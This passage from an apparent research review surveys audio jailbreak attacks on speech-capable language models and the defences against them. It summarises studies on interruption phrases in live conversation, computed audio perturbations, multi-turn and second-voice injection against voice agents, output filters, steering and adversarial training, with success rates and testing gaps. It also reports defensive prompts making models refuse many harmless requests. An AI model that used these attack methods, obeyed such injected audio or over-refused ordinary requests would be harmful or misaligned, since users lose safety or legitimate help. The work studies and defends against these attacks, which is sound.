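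Some of the paper's figures also conflict. On one set of recordings, AudioGuard's combined accuracy is 89.0 per cent, but the sound classifier alone scores 79.0 per cent. If a correct result requires both parts to be right, the combined score cannot be higher than either part's.

Kang and colleagues measured how well AudioGuard classifies a fixed collection of recordings. They did not put it in front of a language model and count the forbidden answers that remained, so none of these figures is an attack success rate. A guard that is right about 90 per cent of the time on single recordings could still fail when an attacker tries 20 or 600 versions of one request.

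### Defensive prompts and output filters

In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, the defensive prompt was much better than VoiceShield at preventing forbidden answers, especially against repeated sampling. But it also led the ten models to refuse far more harmless requests, nearly half on average. Of the 200 plain requests, harmful and harmless together, the number that all ten models answered fell from 23 without a defence to 2 with the prompt.

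Feng and colleagues' averages suggest that the two defences are about equally precise, although the paper describes VoiceShield as the more precise. VoiceShield increased benign refusals by 13.6 percentage points and reduced attack success by 8.0 points, a ratio of roughly 1.7. The prompt had larger effects on both, increasing benign refusals by 29.0 points and reducing attack success by 18.1, a ratio of roughly 1.6.

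The trade-off between blocking attacks and refusing benign requests was much better on some models than on others. On Fun-Audio-Chat, VoiceShield and the defensive prompt each raised the benign refusal rate from 14 to 26 per cent, but VoiceShield lowered the average attack success rate from 17.7 to 12.5 per cent, while the prompt lowered it to 4.3. On Audio Flamingo 3, the prompt nearly eliminated successful attacks but raised benign refusals from 6 to 53 per cent. The prompt also made some attacks more successful. On Voxtral-Small, content dilution succeeded 39 per cent of the time without the prompt and 50 per cent with it. The Voxtral models have no separate field for developer instructions, so Feng and colleagues had to put the prompt in the user's message, which may have weakened it.

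Peng and colleagues tested three other defensive prompts in JALMBench, along with two output filters, which check the model's answer before the user receives it. The averages cover plain requests and eight attacks on twelve models. For three attacks that use many tries, the last column gives the increase in the number of tries needed when the attack still succeeded.

| Defence | Type | Average success rate | Extra tries needed |
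|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.7% | |
| Llama Guard 3 | Output filter | 35.7% | 119% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Output filter | 43.1% | 72% |
| JailbreakBench | Prompt | 43.7% | 16% |
| FigStep | Prompt | 40.5% | 32% |
| AdaShield | Prompt | 34.1% | 64% |

The Llama Guard 3 filter lowered the success rate of plain requests from 21.5 to 0.4 per cent, but it lowered the persuasion attack's success rate only from 90.4 to 82.1 per cent. The persuasion attack has 40 chances to produce a harmful answer that the filter misses.

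In JALMBench, the best defensive prompt, AdaShield, cut successful attacks by about a third, while Feng and colleagues' prompt cut them by almost three quarters. JALMBench allows some attacks far more tries, which probably explains part of the gap. The two studies also used different prompts and models.

Peng and colleagues measured the effect of defences on ordinary users differently, by testing accuracy on 455 spoken multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. AdaShield reduced accuracy by up to 6.3 per cent, and the output filters hardly affected it. These results are not directly comparable with the 29-point rise in benign refusals in the other study, because even a cautious model is unlikely to refuse general-knowledge questions. Harmless requests that mention drugs, violence or politics are a harder test, and a developer worried about misuse is likely to block them.

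### Noise, internal activations and retraining

Other defences change the sound or the model. Feng and colleagues describe several but did not test them, and they summarise the published results in general terms, without success rates.

The simplest defence is to add random noise to every recording before the model receives it. The noise is meant to disrupt the exact pattern a computed perturbation depends on. Peri and colleagues tried this in *SpeechGuard*, and Su and colleagues in a method called SmoothGuard. According to Feng and colleagues, changes of this kind can make models more robust with limited loss of usefulness.

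The effects of random changes mostly cancel one another, so noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation does not simply drown it out. If noise helps, it is probably because it moves the model to a point where the perturbation no longer pushes the output toward what the attacker wants. Noise should do little against narrative framing, which does not rely on a delicate pattern in the audio.

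ALMGuard, by Jin and colleagues, defends models with an audio perturbation, a method attackers also use. It adds a computed change to selected frequency bands of every incoming recording. The change is meant to make refusals more likely by activating the model's own safety behaviour, while leaving the words understandable. It could also make the model refuse harmless requests.

Two defences change the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it works. SARSteer, by Lin and colleagues, compares activations for harmful prompts with those for the same kind of input plus a refusal. The difference gives a direction that points towards refusing. In its general form, this kind of steering replaces each activation vector *h* with

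*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *v* is the refusal direction and *α* sets how hard to push. A larger *α* should stop more attacks and refuse more harmless requests, so its designers face much the same trade-off as the author of a defensive prompt.

SPIRIT, a more selective defence by Djanibekov and colleagues, finds the neurons that react most strongly to adversarial recordings and sets their values to zero or replaces them while the model answers. The researchers also computed perturbations to attack speech models. Their defence assumes that an attack works through a limited set of neurons. If an attacker can find an attack that works through other neurons, changing the first set may not be enough.

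Both methods need access to the model's internals but leave its weights alone. Adversarial training changes the weights. In simplified form, the developer solves

choose weights *θ* to minimise the average over recordings of [ max over |*δ*ⱼ| ≤ *ε* of loss(*θ*, *x* + *δ*) ]

where the loss is low when the model responds safely. The inner step computes the most damaging perturbation *δ* for the current weights, and the outer step adjusts the weights to resist it. Alexos and colleagues did this with synthetic harmful recordings on a fairly small speech model. Feng and colleagues report that it was safer than the same kind of model with standard safety training. The method is expensive because every training step contains an attack, and the model learns to resist only the kinds of change that the developer included.

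SEA, by Lu and colleagues, retrains models on synthetic internal representations in place of real harmful recordings, which are scarce. Yang and colleagues retrain the model to change how it represents harmful and harmless requests, aiming to improve safety without increasing refusals of harmless ones.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows that a product uses a particular guard can look for a request that gets past both the guard and the model. Feng and colleagues did not test VoiceShield or their defensive prompt against such an attacker, and Kang and colleagues did not test AudioGuard against one. Repeated sampling tests a defence to some extent, but it does not adapt the attack to that defence.

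JALMBench comes closer to testing an attacker who adapts to the defence. *AdvWave* revises its request after each answer, and Peng and colleagues counted the rounds it needed under each defence, so the attack seems to have received answers from the defended system. It still succeeded 76 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the defence. Successful attacks took 3.9 rounds on average under the JailbreakBench prompt, slightly fewer than the 4.3 they took with no defence. But the attacker had no inside knowledge of the filter or prompt and could only react to the answers.

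Feng and colleagues do not say whether SPIRIT, SARSteer, ALMGuard or the noise defences were tested against an attacker who knew how they worked. Such tests matter most for defences that work by disrupting a perturbation the attacker has computed. An attacker might prepare for a noise defence by including random noise when computing the perturbation, much as Chen, Song and colleagues did with room echoes. Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks during training, but a fair test must compute new attacks on the finished weights.

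Limited computing power is a weak excuse for not testing adaptive attacks on open models. Feng and colleagues ran all ten models in their experiment in about 81 hours of computing on single consumer graphics cards, not counting the preparation of the speech. They promise to release their evaluation code, which would let others add an adaptive attacker to the same comparison. Computing a perturbation through both a guard and a model would take longer than 20 random tries, but a team could start with one model and one guard.

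## Which models and conditions remain untested

Researchers have run most audio jailbreak tests on small open models, sending one request at a time as a sound file, usually in a synthetic voice. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of ten models has the same limits. They tested no closed commercial system and no live voice assistant. The test speech came from text-to-speech software, so it lacked the hesitations and natural accents of real users, and it never passed through a loudspeaker and a microphone. They also left out multi-turn attacks and white-box attackers who adapt to a defence.

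The table shows which combinations of access and setting have public studies. "Repeated" means at least two independent groups have tested the combination, though not necessarily with the same attack. "Injection" means we found only one study, which is about audio prompt injection.

| Access | Small open models | Current commercial models | Over-the-air playback | Live two-way conversation | Several turns | Tool-using agents |
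|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Repeated | None found | Once | Once | None found | Once (injection) |
| Grey-box | Once | None found | None found | None found | None found | Once (injection) |
| Black-box | Repeated | Once (injection) | Repeated | Once | Once | Once (injection) |

"Current" means released in the year to October 2026. This excludes GPT-4o and the Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models, which several groups have jailbroken. "Several turns" means more than two.

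The marks are based on the studies already described and a short search in October 2026, which consisted of four queries on one preprint server. The search did not cover news, the wider web or companies' own safety reports, and none of the queries was specifically for tests of current commercial models, playback, natural speech or non-speech sound. "None found" is therefore weak evidence that no study exists, especially in the second and third columns. The mark for white-box playback may also be too low, since Feng and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Sadasivan and colleagues on making computed sounds more robust to physical conditions.

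Ten of the 18 cells contain no jailbreak study, and the four marked "injection" are based on only two papers. Each cell also covers only one setting, but a home voice assistant may combine playback, live conversation and tools.

### Attackers with partial knowledge

Grey-box attacks, which assume partial access to a model, have been tested least, probably because researchers usually have either full access to an open model or almost none to a closed one. Public encoders still make grey-box attacks realistic, but Ziv and colleagues did not test refusals in their encoder attack.

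A team could test three of the untested conditions with one open model. Testers with access only to the model's encoder would use it to create an attack sound, then check whether the sound still works through a loudspeaker, in a live conversation and on the third turn. They could give the model a harmless rule, such as never naming a colour, and count how often the sound makes it break the rule. This would show whether the sound still affects the model under those conditions, without anyone having to produce a working jailbreak. It would not predict how often the model gives dangerous answers, because a rule in the instructions may be easier to break than a trained refusal.

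### Live two-way conversation

A full-duplex model listens while it speaks, so a user can interrupt it. In *DuplexJail*, Roh, Chandran and colleagues (2026) tested four open full-duplex models with 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and 200 from HarmBench. After each request, they played a short, fixed phrase that encouraged the model to go on. The phrase came either after a short delay, when the model would often already be speaking, or after the answer had ended. A classifier then judged a transcript of everything the model said. The table gives success rates for the phrase that worked best in a preliminary test, at the longer of two delays.

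| Model | Requests | No phrase | After a short delay | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | AdvBench | 6.5% | 40.3% | 31.2% |
| PersonaPlex-RL | AdvBench | 9.4% | 48.7% | 37.9% |
| FLM-Audio | AdvBench | 19.3% | 18.6% | 20.2% |
| BayLing-Duplex | AdvBench | 41.2% | 15.3% | 40.3% |
| PersonaPlex | HarmBench | 11.0% | 20.5% | 23.7% |
| PersonaPlex-RL | HarmBench | 14.7% | 24.8% | 28.3% |
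| FLM-Audio | HarmBench | 6.5% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| BayLing-Duplex | HarmBench | 31.3% | 8.8% | 25.7% |

On PersonaPlex with AdvBench, using the phrase as an ordinary follow-up produced almost three quarters of the increase. On HarmBench, the follow-up worked better than the delayed phrase on all four models. HarmBench is the fairer test because the researchers chose the phrase by trying candidates on PersonaPlex with AdvBench. With the shorter delay, the interruption did slightly better than the follow-up on PersonaPlex and slightly worse on PersonaPlex-RL.

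The phrase's wording seems to matter more than the interruption. In the preliminary test, several milder phrases lowered the success rate on PersonaPlex from 6.2 per cent to almost zero. The researchers point out that the lower rates on BayLing-Duplex don't necessarily mean it became safer, since an interruption may have cut its answers short.

They also tried waiting until the model's text output showed a refusal before playing the phrase. On AdvBench this did no better than the longer fixed delay, so an attacker who can hear the model but can't see its text is at little disadvantage.

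In the white-box study, *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) computed perturbations against an agent modelled on Moshi, an open full-duplex model. The attacks made it give a chosen response in 91.7 per cent of trials, silenced it in 88.4 per cent and jailbroke it in 76.2 per cent. They do not report how often the same harmful requests succeeded without a perturbation, so it is unclear how much the attack added to the jailbreak rate. Their playback test used simulated rooms and covered only the chosen-response attack, whose success rate fell to 46.3 per cent.

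Unlike Feng and colleagues' comparison, this study includes a white-box attacker who knows the defence. After the researchers retrained the agent with specially shaped noise, this attacker jailbroke it 9.1 per cent of the time. The same two people designed both the attack and the defence, so another group would need to attack the retrained agent to confirm this result.

A fuller test of live conversation would play the same exchange with no interruption, a neutral interruption and a persuasive one, at a range of delays. It should also include harmless requests to check whether the model refuses whenever someone interrupts, which would spoil ordinary conversation.

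### Several turns

Feng and colleagues report that the MUSE framework moves from harmless to harmful questions over several turns, and that a benchmark by Wu and colleagues puts speech models under sustained deceptive pressure. They also cite Ivry and Watanabe as evidence that malicious instructions inserted in the middle of a spoken conversation can get past safety filters, but Ivry and Watanabe tested something else.

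Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, measured how well models recognise harm in a finished conversation. They took 100 harmless synthetic dialogues of three to ten turns and replaced one turn at a time with unsafe speech, in eight categories and at five levels of severity. This gave 24,000 dialogues. Each model then rated how safe a dialogue was, from 0 to 1. If *s*₀ is the average score for harmless dialogues and *s*ᵢ the average at severity *i*, then

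sensitivity = the smallest value of *s*₀ − *s*ᵢ over the five severities

A sensitivity near 0 means that the judge barely detects harm at one or more levels. The study did not test any model with jailbreaks, so the results do not show how easily a conversation can weaken a model's refusals.

The success of multi-turn audio jailbreaks would be hard to measure with an automated judge. A text-only Llama model had a sensitivity of 0.457 with perfect transcripts, but only 0.282 with transcripts from a large Whisper model. Whisper got only about 2 per cent of words wrong in the unsafe turns, so a few missing words can evidently hide the harm. The best of the three audio models in the main comparison reached 0.280. The Llama model's sensitivity also changed by an average of 0.31 depending on whether the unsafe turn came first or last. Anyone using such a judge to test multi-turn jailbreaks would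 need people to check samples from early, middle and late turns.

White-box attacks over several turns are harder to build because the attacker has to compute the next sound without knowing how the model will respond to the previous one. This may be why public research has not tested them. The closest evidence is the follow-up condition in *DuplexJail*, which has only two turns and does not use computed sounds.

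A black-box test could start sooner. Testers could run the same ten-turn conversations typed and spoken, and compare each one with ten separate requests. Without the separate requests, they couldn't tell whether a longer conversation succeeds more often only because it includes more attempts.

### Agents that use tools

*VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models use tools to carry out spoken requests, such as booking a cab. The benchmark has 6,134 synthetic recordings, 736 of which contain harmful requests. The table shows how often each model refused these requests in English and in six Indian languages. The last three systems are cascaded and use Whisper to transcribe the speech.

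| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 19.7% | 4.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.5% | 15.3% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 51.8% | 2.7% |
| Whisper and Qwen3 8B | 56.0% | 46.5% |
| Whisper and Gemma 3 27B | 59.6% | 38.2% |
| Whisper and Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 47.1% |

These refusal rates probably make the models look safer than they are. Every harmful request came with an instruction to refuse such requests, and when Jain and colleagues removed that instruction in a smaller test, the Gemma and Llama systems refused about a quarter as often.

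However, a failure to refuse may not lead to a harmful action. Qwen2.5-Omni produced correctly structured tool calls less than 2 per cent of the time on harmless English tasks, so it would probably get most of the harmful ones wrong too. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of dropping the transcript, because the cascaded systems use different language models, some of them much larger.

A better test would pair each harmful task with a harmless one that needs the same tools and the same number of steps. Testers could then calculate

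relative compliance = harmful tasks completed / matched harmless tasks completed

A model that completes 3 per cent of the harmful tasks and 4 per cent of the harmless ones has a relative compliance of 0.75. It does little damage now only because it is bad at using tools. A more capable version might do far more damage if its refusals did not improve.

Research on third-party attacks has gone further. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a 2026 survey of audio agents on edge devices, bases its account of tool manipulation largely on general studies of agent security. It also cites Aegis, an evaluation that found failures in how voice agents handle privileges and resources. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tests attacks in which a second voice gives an instruction while the user is still talking. Across 11 agents and 2,160 attack recordings, the highest success rate it highlights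 is 69.1 per cent, for a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A defence that separates the voices and checks them for consistency reduced the attack's success but raised more false alarms when many people were speaking.

None of this shows how often a user can talk a voice agent into a harmful action that it would refuse if the user typed the request. Researchers can measure this without real accounts or victims. *Piggybacking on Perception* ran its tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and Chen, Wang and colleagues used placeholder web and email addresses when they tested tool misuse. A jailbreak test could use the same precautions and record each attempted tool call.

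### Current commercial models

Cost is one reason there are so few results for commercial models. Jain and colleagues, for example, left out GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro for this reason. The Gemini 3 Pro result covers injection, not whether the model gives forbidden answers.

A small repeat would still be useful. Sending the 159 requests from 2024 in up to 20 altered versions each would take at most 3,180 calls per model. The success rate at 20 tries could support a cautious forecast of the rate at about 200 tries. Testers should also send the same requests as text, with the same number of tries, and record the date and exact model version, since companies can change a hosted model without notice. They could warn the developer first and publish success rates without the recordings that worked.

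### Human voices, languages and other sounds

Synthetic speech lets researchers easily change the voice while keeping the words fixed, but it may not affect a model as human speech does. Ivry and Watanabe checked for bias by remaking turns in harmless dialogues with their own text-to-speech system, which raised the safety scores by 0.014 to 0.031. The original dialogues were also synthetic, so this check compared one artificial voice with another. Hughes and colleagues are an important exception because they used human recordings, but people reading from a script don't speak as they would to an assistant at home.

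A test with several human speakers for each accent should include synthetic versions of the same requests for comparison. The volunteers should know what they will read and be free to decline. In a first test, the volunteers could ask a model to break a rule that is harmless to break, so that nobody has to record dangerous requests.

Studies have also covered few languages. Feng and colleagues used seven European languages, including English, as well as Chinese, Japanese and Korean. *VoiceAgentBench* adds Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam, but its harmful requests are not jailbreaks. Kimi-Audio's fall from 51.8 to 2.7 per cent is a good reason to test jailbreaks in these languages next. Fluent speakers would need to check the translations and the answers.

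For sounds other than speech, most of the evidence comes from noise computed to break refusals or from sounds added to a spoken request. Much less is known about sounds that carry part of the request's meaning, as when a user plays a recording of a machine and asks how to disable it. In the small 2024 test with gunfire and explosions, models still refused. Researchers could pair the same written question with a harmless sound and then with one that makes the request dangerous, to see whether a model answers the first and refuses the second.

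### Answers in speech

Even when a model answers aloud, researchers usually judge its words as text. Roh, Chandran and colleagues transcribed the spoken answers with Whisper, then ran a classifier on the transcripts. Transcription may have caused the classifier to miss some harmful answers, since small transcription errors considerably weakened the text judge in *LALM-as-a-Judge*.

Live speech also gives a safeguard less time to act. An output filter can hold back a written answer until it has checked the whole text, but a live assistant would have to pause before speaking or risk saying something harmful before the filter stops it. Researchers could measure this on an open model by recording how many seconds of a forbidden answer a listener hears before the filter stops it. If the model produces both text and speech, they should also compare the two, since a filter that reads only the text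 would miss any difference.

### Gaps that only developers can close

Outside researchers could run most of these tests on open models, including those on human voices, languages, multiple turns, tool use and live conversation. With more money, they could also run the black-box tests on commercial products. White-box tests of closed models need the developer's help because the weights are private. The developer could run an outside team's attack software on its own computers and let the team publish the success rate, without releasing the weights.

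Private filters create another problem. For a product with filters on both sides of the model, the chance that a harmful request gets a forbidden answer is

P(request passes the input filter) × P(model complies, if it receives the request) × P(answer passes the output filter, if the model complies)

An outsider can measure only the product of the three. A measured rate of 2 per cent could come from a model that complies 40 per cent of the time behind filters that stop 95 per cent of those cases, or from an unfiltered model that complies 2 per cent of the time. The difference matters to a business that uses the model without the filters, and to anyone trying to predict what an attacker could do after getting past them. Developers could publish all three figures without explaining how the filters work.

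Logs are also private, but a company could search a sample of its own for repeated, slightly altered recordings or for tool calls that do not match the user's request. Voice recordings are personal data, so the search would have to follow users' consent and the company's limits on keeping audio. Publishing only the number of suspected attacks and the number of conversations searched would protect users' privacy and give researchers a first estimate of real misuse.
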